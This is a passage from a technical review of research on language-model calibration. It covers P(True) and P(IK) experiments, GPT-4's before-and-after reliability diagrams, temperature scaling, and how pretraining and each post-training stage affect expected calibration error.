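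This test is better evidence of knowledge than the lettered one, because the model can no longer rely on the other options looking worse. It is still an easy version of the task, because exactly half the proposed answers are true, which helps a model that starts from 50%, and a wrong option picked at random may be obviously implausible.

Other models have done worse at judging single answers. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B individual options from MMLU questions that it reliably got right, it accepted 98% of the correct options but rejected only 44% of the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong option isn't necessarily miscalibration, since the model might have given it only a 55% probability of being correct, but the result shows that a model can reliably pick the best option and still fail to reject the others. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) calibration errors between 0.02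 and 0.19 for six open base models on MMLU, so Anthropic's good result holds for some models but not others.

### Judging its own answers

In the experiments that bear most directly on the general claim, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The researchers then show it the question with that answer and ask whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues did this with trivia questions (TriviaQA), missing words in stories (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and programming problems (HumanEval).

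Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, it was above 50% for nearly all answers, right or wrong. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The paper calls the first condition zero-shot, but the prompt contained six worked judgements that the researchers had written, on trivia, sums and similar topics. The improvement therefore comes from having more examples, or from having examples of the same task, rather than simply from seeing how to judge answers.

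The second reason seems more likely, because examples of the same task reveal how often the model is right. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of programming problems. If it has no information about its success rate and starts every judgement near 50%, its P(True) will be far too high. Twenty examples, about two of them marked true, would correct this. The paper's results also hint at this explanation, since extra examples mainly improved calibration and did much less for the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If this is the reason, the good 20-shot calibration depends heavily on information that the researchers put into the prompt.

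Some of the good calibration is also trivial. The smaller models got almost everything wrong on arithmetic, school mathematics and programming, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that those models were well calibrated only because they always predicted failure.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. The researchers suggest that a model's wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible, and that it may be overconfident about what it has written. In support, they report that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Showing a model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them improved its judgment on tasks with short answers, but helped less on programming and school mathematics.

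Even so, answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But a model can rank its answers well without being calibrated, and the evidence for calibration on free-form answers depends on giving the model 20 examples of the task.

### Predicting whether it knows

In a last group of experiments, Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate, before answering, the probability that an answer they sampled would be right. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". The base models could not give this estimate when prompted, so the researchers added an extra output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that were right.

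Results from a fine-tuned model like this don't directly test the popular claim that pretrained models are well calibrated, but they show how poorly calibration can generalize to other tasks. The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions but often poorly calibrated, and mostly underconfident, elsewhere. On Lambada its Brier score was 0.431, considerably worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning a probability of 50% every time. After it was also trained on Lambada and two other tasks, its Lambada score improved to 0.108.

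P(IK) responded sensibly to context. It was 18% for a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. When the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

Anthropic trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different pretraining data to test whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects what that particular model knows or just how hard the question is. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the second model got right. The second model showed a similar gap in favor of the questions that only it got right. P(IK) therefore reflects some self-knowledge, but probably mostly question difficulty.

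### One temperature for a post-trained model

Kadavath and colleagues also took a small step towards a comparison that earlier studies lacked, between a large base model and a post-trained model made from it. In what they call a quick experiment, they tested models that Anthropic had trained from the same base models, using RLHF, to be helpful and harmless. The calibration of these models looked very poor on three evaluations, but dividing the logits by 2.5 on all three removed most of the error.

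A temperature of 2.5 is a strong correction. If a model gives 0.97 to its top option and 0.01 to each of the other three, the top option is 97 times as probable as any other. Dividing the logits by 2.5 raises that ratio to the power 1/2.5, which gives about 6.2, and the probability of the top option drops to

$$\frac{97^{0.4}}{97^{0.4}+3}\approx\frac{6.2}{9.2}\approx 0.68.$$

Adjusting the temperature therefore lowers the model's probability for an answer from almost 1 to about two-thirds. The order of the options stays the same, so the success of this adjustment suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left the information in them intact. The researchers expected this kind of exaggeration because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's output on whatever earns the most reward. They also warned that heavier training might do damage that changing the temperature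 can't fix.

They don't explain how they chose the temperature of 2.5. If they chose it by looking at the same three evaluations, the result shows that a good constant exists, but not that anyone could have found it in advance. Later work suggests that how the temperature is chosen matters. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted a temperature for four open post-trained models, once on general instructions with replies and once on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The table gives the top-answer ECE.

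| Model | No correction | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single constant fitted on questions similar to those in the test calibrated the models very well, even though the test mixed questions from four benchmarks. This agrees with the Anthropic experiment. A constant fitted on general instructions worsened the calibration of two of the four models.

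In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found little improvement from a single temperature with chat data. It lowered the calibration error of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They attribute this to answer tokens being a small part of any reply, so the best single temperature for the whole text is a poor one for the answers. When they trained a small extra network to pick a temperature for each token, the error fell to 0.125.

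Xie et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. both cite the Anthropic paper as evidence that post-training harms calibration. The paper's experiment does support that, but it is also evidence that the harm can be shallow, which both citations leave out.

### How much weight the study can bear

All four models come from one company and one training recipe, and differ mainly in size. The results show convincingly that calibration improved with scale within that recipe, but can't show that another company's base models would behave the same way. Anthropic never released the weights, so outsiders can't rerun the tests with other prompts or questions.

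The paper describes no error bars or confidence intervals for its calibration curves. This hardly matters for the large collections, since MMLU supplies about 56,000 option probabilities, or 5,600 per bin, and chance moves a bin of that size by less than one percentage point. Chance has a larger effect on small benchmarks. With 650 questions and top-answer scoring, each of ten bins holds 65 answers, and at 50% confidence even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected gap of about five percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Many BIG-bench tasks have fewer than 650 questions, so their individual calibration errors are unreliable.

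But chance does not explain all the bad results. An appendix figure shows BIG-bench tasks with what the paper calls "fairly bad calibration". Kadavath and colleagues chose tasks with many questions so that the statistics would be good. The near-diagonal curve for BIG-bench as a whole therefore includes tasks on which the model was clearly miscalibrated, and overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. The combined curve may be a poor guide for someone who uses a model for only one kind of question.

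The study provides less evidence that language models are calibrated on ordinary text than its wording suggests. It states as known that language models' token probabilities are calibrated, citing a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. That paper tested image and document classifiers, and is best known for finding that modern neural networks are overconfident. Anthropic's own experiments measured calibration on answers to questions, not on ordinary text.

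The remaining concern is the format, which the researchers chose after surveying several. In the caption to the MMLU and TruthfulQA curves, they write that the options appear in "a favorable format". If they had tried twenty formats and reported the best one, the good calibration would partly be luck. There are decent reasons to think this did not happen. The layout was already in use for Gopher, the argument about paraphrases is a reason to use letters whatever the results, and the researchers used the same layout for every benchmark instead of tuning it to each. They also published the formats that did badly.

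The favourable format is fair for testing the exam claim, which is about lettered questions, so the study is strong evidence for that claim in one family of models. The same format seriously limits what the study can show about the general claim. A person with their own question usually has no list of options that is sure to contain the right answer, and when the researchers removed that guarantee by adding "none of the above", the models were no longer well calibrated.

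## OpenAI's 2023 calibration plot for GPT-4

Anthropic's study showed its calibration errors only as points on graphs. A year later, OpenAI (2023) published two reliability diagrams for GPT-4, one before post-training and one after, and printed the calibration error inside each. People now cite these diagrams for both halves of the popular view, although the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes them in only a caption and two sentences.

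The left diagram shows the base model, which has an ECE of 0.007. The right one shows the post-trained model, which has an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as large. OpenAI labelled this model "ppo", after proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Both diagrams cover "a subset of the MMLU dataset". They bin the probabilities of all four letters, so they use all-option scoring, as Anthropic's diagrams did.

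OpenAI calls pretrained GPT-4 "highly calibrated" and says its calibration is worse after post-training. It makes both claims in a section on GPT-4's limitations, just after warning that the model can be confidently wrong. In the launch announcement, OpenAI attributed the decline to "our current post-training process", as quoted by a reader in *GPT-4*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. That wording leaves open whether a different process would reduce calibration less.

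With five solved examples in the prompt, the base model got 86.4% of MMLU questions right, so it did not achieve its low calibration error trivially, by spreading probability evenly over the options.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI doesn't give the size of the subset or explain how it chose the questions. It may have drawn them at random or taken them all from a few subjects, and calibration on a few subjects can differ a lot from calibration on the whole exam.

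The prompts used for the diagrams are also unknown. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI says it gave GPT-4 five solved examples for the headline exam score. For the translated versions of the exam, it used three examples and an opening line that called the model knowledgeable and intelligent. Solved examples improved the calibration of GPT-3 and of Anthropic's models. If OpenAI gave the base model examples and the post-trained model only the question, the prompts would explain part of the difference between the diagrams.

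There are no error bars, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the ECE. It may have used top answers only, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI published no calibration results on a second dataset. It had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench, Anthropic's largest source of questions, into GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. It tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA before and after post-training, but reported only accuracy, which improved a lot.

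The most serious omission is that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The training data matter most here because, if they contained many multiple-choice exam questions with answers, the base model had practised this task, and its calibration would be a poor guide to that of models that had seen fewer. OpenAI did add questions from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks to the pretraining data, so those data were not just text as people happened to write it.

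OpenAI checked whether the training data contained MMLU questions. It took 1,000 random questions, stripped out spaces and symbols, and searched the training data for three 50-character pieces of each. It estimated that about 0.6% of the exam was contaminated, though the search would miss reworded questions. Under all-option scoring, 0.6% contamination could change the ECE by at most 0.003, and probably by much less.

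### How small 0.007 is

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero by chance, so we can work out roughly how many questions OpenAI would have needed to get 0.007. Suppose there are ten bins with $n$ options in each, and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.05 over the options. Setting the expected chance gap from the earlier formula equal to 0.007 gives

$$n=\frac{2\times 0.05}{\pi\times 0.007^2}\approx 650.$$

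Ten bins of 650 options make 6,500 options, or about 1,600 questions. On a smaller test, we would expect a perfectly calibrated model to score worse than GPT-4 did.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. A calibrated model that assigned 86% probability to its top answer on every question and split the rest evenly among the other options would have an average of about 0.06. Real models are more confident in some answers than others, which lowers the average.

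The bins matter more:

- With twenty equally full bins, the test would need twice as many questions, about 3,200.
- If $p(1-p)$ were 0.01 in half of the ten bins and 0.09 in the other half, about 1,300 questions would be enough.
- Equal-width bins would fill very unevenly, because most options get a probability close to 0 or 1. Suppose 68% of the options fall in the lowest bin, with an average probability of 0.015, and 17% in the highest, with an average of 0.98. If the remaining 15% are spread evenly over the other eight bins, the answer is again about 1,300.

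The formula also treats the four options of a question as independent, although exactly one of them is right. This slightly overstates the noise when several options from the same question fall in the same bin.

At these sizes, chance alone would produce an ECE of 0.007 on average, but OpenAI could also have got 0.007 on a smaller test by luck. With 600 questions and ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.011 and would score 0.007 or lower roughly one time in twenty. On the whole exam of 14,000 questions, chance would contribute only 0.002, so most of the 0.007 would be real calibration error.

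The missing sample size is therefore less of a problem than it first seems. Noise tends to raise the ECE, so a score this low would be harder to get on a small test, unless OpenAI tried several subsets and published the best one. The base model's true calibration error on these questions, measured with the same bins, is probably below one percentage point. That is strong evidence for the exam claim about this one model, though errors in different subjects could cancel out within a bin.

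An ECE of 0.007 would be even more impressive if OpenAI computed it from top answers only. The average of $p(1-p)$ would then be nearer 0.09, and a perfectly calibrated model would need almost 12,000 questions to reach it. OpenAI would be unlikely to call that much of MMLU "a subset", so the ECE probably covers all the options, as the diagrams do.

### How bad 0.074 is

Under all-option scoring, overconfidence can't give a model as accurate as GPT-4 an ECE much larger than 0.074. GPT-4's error is therefore less mild than it looks next to the 0.42 of the small Gemma 3 chat model described earlier.

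Take a model that puts all its probability on one letter and is right a share $a$ of the time. Its top option has a gap of $1-a$. Each of the other three gets a probability of zero but is right $(1-a)/3$ of the time. The ECE is therefore

$$\tfrac14(1-a)+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1-a}{3}=\frac{1-a}{2}.$$

With GPT-4's accuracy of 86.4%, this is 0.068. So the post-trained model's letter probabilities were about as badly calibrated as if it had given 100% probability to every answer it chose. This assumes that its accuracy on the subset was close to the base model's on the whole exam, which seems plausible because on a range of other multiple-choice exams the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained one 74.0%. GPT-4's error is smaller than the Gemma model's mainly because GPT-4 is right more often, and partly because of the scoring.

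*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, reported a milder result after scoring the selected answers to practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

In that 2023 paper, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. GPT-4's result covers only one part of the curve, but a model that was certain of everything would not produce it. The post-trained GPT-4's probabilities may therefore depend a good deal on the questions and the prompt.

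### What a letter probability means after post-training

According to OpenAI's caption, the right-hand diagram shows calibration based on probabilities taken from the model's logits. The diagram alarmed some early readers. One in the LessWrong thread thought that OpenAI had asked the model how sure it was, and that RLHF had taught it to exaggerate to please its raters. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, replied that "calibration" almost always refers to probabilities taken from the logits.

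Christiano also argued that the result is roughly what we should want. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that the answer is A and a 20% chance that it is B. If it picks letters at those rates, it is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always picks A. Training that rewards good answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though the model's estimate has not changed. This makes the probability of a letter closer to a choice of what to say than a prediction of what comes next, which is what it is in a base model.

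Others in the discussion replied that calibrated logits are still useful. Pretraining directly rewards a model for accurate probabilities, so a researcher can read them off without relying on the model's stated uncertainty. RLHF could in principle do the same if its reward were highest when the model's probabilities matched its real uncertainty, but the usual reward doesn't have this property. I think both sides are right because they are answering different questions.

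The plot is good evidence that post-training made one measure of GPT-4's confidence less reliable, but weak evidence that the model lost the information needed to tell which of its answers are likely to be correct.

Christiano's account doesn't fit the diagram perfectly. If the model always put all its probability on its best answer, the middle bins would be empty, but the right-hand diagram has bars there. Those bars lie closer to the diagonal between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation. It distinguishes a model's uncertainty about which answer is right from its uncertainty about the format of the reply, and concludes that post-trained models are overconfident partly because they conflate the two. On this view, training a model to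 be sure that it should reply with a letter can also make it too sure of which letter.

If post-training mainly changes what the output probabilities mean, a post-trained model might still be able to report its uncertainty in another way. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They had five post-trained models give short free-form answers to questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ (science exam questions). They estimated each model's own probabilities by sampling ten answers to every question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. They compared this with verbalised confidence, using several prompts. The table gives the ECE for sampling and for a prompt that asks for four guesses with a probability for each.

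| Model | TriviaQA: sampled | TriviaQA: written | SciQ: sampled | SciQ: written | TruthfulQA: sampled | TruthfulQA: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

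The written confidences had the lower error in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons, which supports Christiano's distinction between what a model outputs and how confident it is. The paper's definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so it is safest to compare these numbers only with one another. Christiano had also guessed that written confidences would do much worse than a base model's logits, but Tian and colleagues could not test that for GPT-4 or Claude because they had no access to the base models.

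### How the plot became the standard citation

Readers soon applied the GPT-4 result to tasks that OpenAI had not tested. Laird, who writes about forecasting global catastrophes, took the diagrams to mean that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster of events, but corrected himself after reading Christiano's comments. Months later, a commenter on another LessWrong thread, *Are language models good at making predictions*, wrote that base models have "perfect calibration" in some cases. OpenAI's result can't establish that base models are well calibrated about future events, because it came from exam questions whose answers were known when the model was trained.

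Researchers often cite *Just Ask for Calibration*, by Tian and colleagues, beside the OpenAI report. The paper's abstract attributes the finding that pretrained models are well calibrated to recent studies, and its five tables of results cover only post-trained models. But Tian and colleagues also compared one base model, Llama-2-70B, with its chat version. They found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the model's probabilities, which they describe as replicating OpenAI's finding.

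The comparison replicates only the direction of the change. A base model can be better calibrated than its chat version and still be poorly calibrated, especially when the chat version has errors as large as those in the table. The paper is reasonable evidence that post-training harms calibration, but it adds little evidence that base models are well calibrated.

Later papers vary in how carefully they use the plot. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints both diagrams and notes that they cover multiple-choice questions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites OpenAI and Anthropic for the claim that RLHF harms calibration, but also runs its own comparison of Llama 2 models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits its claim about base models to multiple-choice tasks, and cites the OpenAI report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration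 even when accuracy improves. The diagrams can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF, because they show the model only before and after all of post-training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues claim more broadly that pretrained models generally have well-calibrated next-token probabilities and that post-training makes their calibration worse. They cite Anthropic's study, Tian and colleagues, OpenAI, and Nakkiran and colleagues. Nakkiran and colleagues study free-form answers, and their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning but doesn't rule it out. Of the four sources, only Anthropic and OpenAI measured the calibration of base models on lettered exam questions, and each tested its own unreleased models.

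## Pythia and LLaMA: calibration during pretraining and after fine-tuning

Anthropic and OpenAI tested models that outsiders could not examine. Zhu and colleagues (2023) used open models, so they could track calibration through pretraining and then measure how it changed when they fine-tuned a base model.

To study pretraining, Zhu and colleagues used Pythia, a set of models in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. The text was the Pile, a large English collection. Each size has 154 public checkpoints, or snapshots of the model saved during training. Zhu and colleagues tested the finished model at every size, and ten checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model between step 256 and the final step, 143,000.

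The models had three tasks:

- Ordinary text: predict the next token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile.
- Names: predict the first token of a name in T-REx, a set of Wikipedia passages with labels on people, places and other entities.
- Exam questions: answer MMLU questions after seeing five solved examples.

The first two tasks had 100,000 samples each. With that many samples and ten bins, chance adds at most about 0.004 to the ECE.

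### Ordinary text

Pythia's calibration error on ordinary text was low at every model size (an ECE below 0.1), and the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached this low error very early in training. After that, the model's accuracy kept rising while its calibration error stayed flat. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even an undertrained model can be well calibrated.

A model can be well calibrated on text even if it predicts text poorly. Suppose a model has learned only how common each token is, and the most common token makes up 4% of all text. If the model gives that token a probability of 4% everywhere, it is right 4% of the time and perfectly calibrated. Further training can make its predictions sharper without having to fix their calibration.

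Still, 0.1 is a loose bound, and the study shows most of its calibration errors only in charts. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) provides a more exact check and a reason to expect base models to pass it.

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Now multiply all the logits $z$ by a constant $\alpha$, which is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1/\alpha$. If $y$ is the token that came next, the loss becomes

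$$L(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\alpha z_y+\log\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}\Bigr].$$

Training can make this change by itself, by scaling the weights of the network's last layer. Once training has converged, a small change in $\alpha$ therefore no longer lowers the loss, so the slope at $\alpha=1$ is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_y]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_j p_j z_j\Bigr].$$

Subtracting each side from the average of $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns the left side into the loss and the right side into the model's average entropy, which is the loss it would have if the next tokens really followed its probabilities. The loss therefore equals the average entropy. $L$ is also convex in $\alpha$, so no other temperature would give a lower loss on the training text.

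Zucchet and Linderman found that the equality held closely for Pythia and for the base versions of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models. It could have failed in practice, because developers often stop pretraining before the loss has converged.

This is good support for the text claim, but the equality concerns an average, which can hide errors on rare kinds of token. This is a real concern, because when Zhu and colleagues tested names separately, calibration depended more strongly on model size and training than it did on ordinary text. Checkpoints from before step 1,000 gave almost no correct answers at any level of confidence.

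### Exam questions

On MMLU, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell during pretraining while its accuracy stayed close to chance, the same pattern as in finished models of increasing size. The error rose only at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, but one checkpoint is weak evidence for that.

The fall in calibration error is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Pythia's confidence also fell as the models grew, and lower confidence is enough to reduce the error of a model that is guessing. For example, if average confidence drops from 0.45 to 0.30 while accuracy stays at 0.26, the ECE falls from roughly 0.19 to 0.04, but the model is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

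A model would give better evidence of self-knowledge if it were right more often when it was more confident. There is little evidence that Pythia does this on MMLU, where Zhu and colleagues describe the results as "very messy".

In an appendix, they repeated the tests on other model families. Calibration improved steadily with size for OPT and LLaMA-2, and also for FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned. The original LLaMA had outliers, which they take as a sign that factors other than size also matter. The two LLaMA families are more informative than Pythia because their larger models score well above chance on MMLU, so they can't be calibrated just by spreading probability evenly across the answers. But LLaMA-2 has only three sizes, so its calibration errors would fall steadily with size one time in six even if their order were random.

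*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested self-knowledge more directly, using pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 and another open model. The models answered trivia questions in a few words, and the researchers measured confidence by adding up the probabilities of answers that meant the same thing. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 52% a tenth of the way through pretraining to 66% at the end.

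In this model's later checkpoints, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time. When Wang and colleagues replaced these confidences with those of an earlier checkpoint, which had no access to the later answers, the figure was still 83%. The confidence ranking therefore mostly reflects which questions are hard, rather than which ones the model can answer at a given checkpoint.

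They then kept only the questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. If confidence follows knowledge, it should be higher at the checkpoint with the right answer. It was higher there about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, after they weighted knowledge gained and knowledge lost equally. Anthropic's comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models had also suggested that models have some self-knowledge, but that question difficulty affects their confidence more.

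### Instruction tuning

To study post-training, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on two datasets of instructions and replies, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples, starting from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by thousands of volunteers, and the researchers took 11,000 English exchanges from it. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, and used equal amounts of data when comparing the two datasets.

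They also compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the network, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm, and so did using LoRA. With LoRA, calibration error often grew by only about 0.001 as training continued. Calibration got worse with more training in almost every version. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the decline came mostly from increased confidence rather than lost knowledge.

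On MMLU, however, models tuned for one epoch on OpenAssistant data, or on Alpaca data with LoRA, were better calibrated than the base model. The researchers suggest this was because the models had become better at following instructions. The gain from OpenAssistant didn't last, as calibration error rose quickly in later epochs. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't have to harm calibration, at least on exam questions, but repeated passes through a small dataset usually harm it.

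Zhu and colleagues think OpenAssistant harmed calibration less because it is more diverse. In a map of the replies by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. Their explanation is plausible, but they admit it is mostly intuition, and the datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them.

After OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on instructions, its entropy still matched its loss on the fine-tuning data, but no longer on the pretraining text. Zucchet and Linderman report that entropy fell on both. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have lowered the loss on the pretraining text, which the model had already learned to fit, so the model probably became overconfident there. This suggests that a model is calibrated on the data it was last trained on and can lose its calibration on other data.

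### A small run of reinforcement learning

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, instruction tuning worsened calibration, but further training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did not noticeably increase the error. They took the model that had trained on Alpaca for three epochs and trained it with PPO for three more, using rewards from a second model that had learned from GPT-4's rankings of replies. Their result differs from the common view that RLHF causes the poor calibration of chat models, which people hold partly because OpenAI labelled the worse of its two GPT-4 calibration diagrams "ppo".

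The run was too small to show that RLHF doesn't harm calibration. It used LoRA, which had already limited the damage from instruction tuning and may have done so again. The batch size was 8, and replies could be at most 128 tokens long. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the reward rose or how much PPO changed the model. If PPO changed the model very little, its calibration would probably not have changed much either. The result also comes from a single model, with rankings by GPT-4 instead of people.

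The starting point matters too, because a model that is already certain of everything can't become more overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* provides an extreme example. In that 2025 paper, reinforcement learning left the ECE of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct at 0.48 on unfamiliar datasets, while accuracy rose from 48% to 51%. A model with 100% confidence in every answer would have had an ECE of 0.52 before training and 0.49 after it. There was almost no room for calibration to get worse. (The paper's table calls the starting model "base", although it is a post-trained model.)

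Reinforcement learning can worsen calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models that already had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 on mathematics became even more overconfident when trained with rewards for correct answers.

### Calibration after each stage of post-training

Some newer open models come with a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, which makes it easier to locate the damage. OLMo 2 went through three stages:

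- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions with good replies.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA after each stage. The table gives the ECE for three ways of measuring confidence. The last samples several answers and checks how closely they agree in meaning.

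| Confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Verbalised | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

The token probabilities became less well calibrated at each of the three stages, starting with SFT. Tan and colleagues show the base model's calibration only in a diagram, but unless its ECE was above 0.114, SFT raised it more than the two later stages combined.

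The other two measures improved over the same stages. By the end, the model's verbalised confidence was slightly better calibrated than its token probabilities. This fits Christiano's point that training on rewards changes what the probabilities mean. It also shows that the same training stage can worsen the calibration of one kind of confidence while improving that of another.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, in which Llama 3.1 8B goes through the same three stages. They asked 22,267 trivia questions and counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

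| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The paper emphasises that near-certain errors rose from 63 to 852. Much of this increase occurred because the model was near-certain more often, including when it was right. The value in the last column, which is a better guide to calibration, roughly tripled. SFT and DPO each added nearly four percentage points, and RLVR added about two.

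These figures need some caution because the paper's tables disagree with one another. The base Llama 3.1 model has 63 near-certain errors in one table, 38 in another and 23 in a third. Its overall accuracy of 55% is also higher than its accuracy on either of the two datasets that make up the test (32% and 49%), which is impossible if all three figures come from the same answers. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because OLMo 2's token probabilities also got worse at each stage.

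Part of the apparent damage may come from the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested three chat models with the usual chat format and then with the plain prompt they had given the base models. The plain prompt removed about half of the extra near-certain errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B.

OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 don't show how much the original form of RLHF harms calibration, because neither includes PPO on human preferences. Their training stages also use different data, so changes in calibration can't be attributed to the training method alone. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) avoids this data problem by training an already instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance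 in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found much better calibration after SFT than after reinforcement learning, even on unfamiliar data.

Zhu and colleagues, who found what looks like the opposite, used a different kind of SFT. They trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions, whereas the training data in *Know When You're Wrong* included correct answers to the kinds of questions in its tests. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues is consistent with both results. It predicts calibration after both pretraining and SFT, since both minimise cross-entropy, but it requires a separate assumption for each test set. That assumption is more likely to hold if the training data resemble the test.

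The ranking of the methods can change within a single reply. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du et al., 2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mathematics problems with different methods. Before reasoning, the version trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. After reasoning, its confidence was more useful than that of any other version. Restricting the vote on the answer to the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57% to 63%, while doing the same for the SFT version lowered accuracy from 60% to 54%. These tests measure how well confidence ranks solutions, so the version trained with reinforcement learning could still have been badly overconfident.

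## Six open base and chat pairs tested on MMLU in 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues produced the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-4 diagrams. They gave MMLU questions to six base models and to the chat model that each base model's developer had made from it. The base models were two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Anyone can download these models and repeat the tests.

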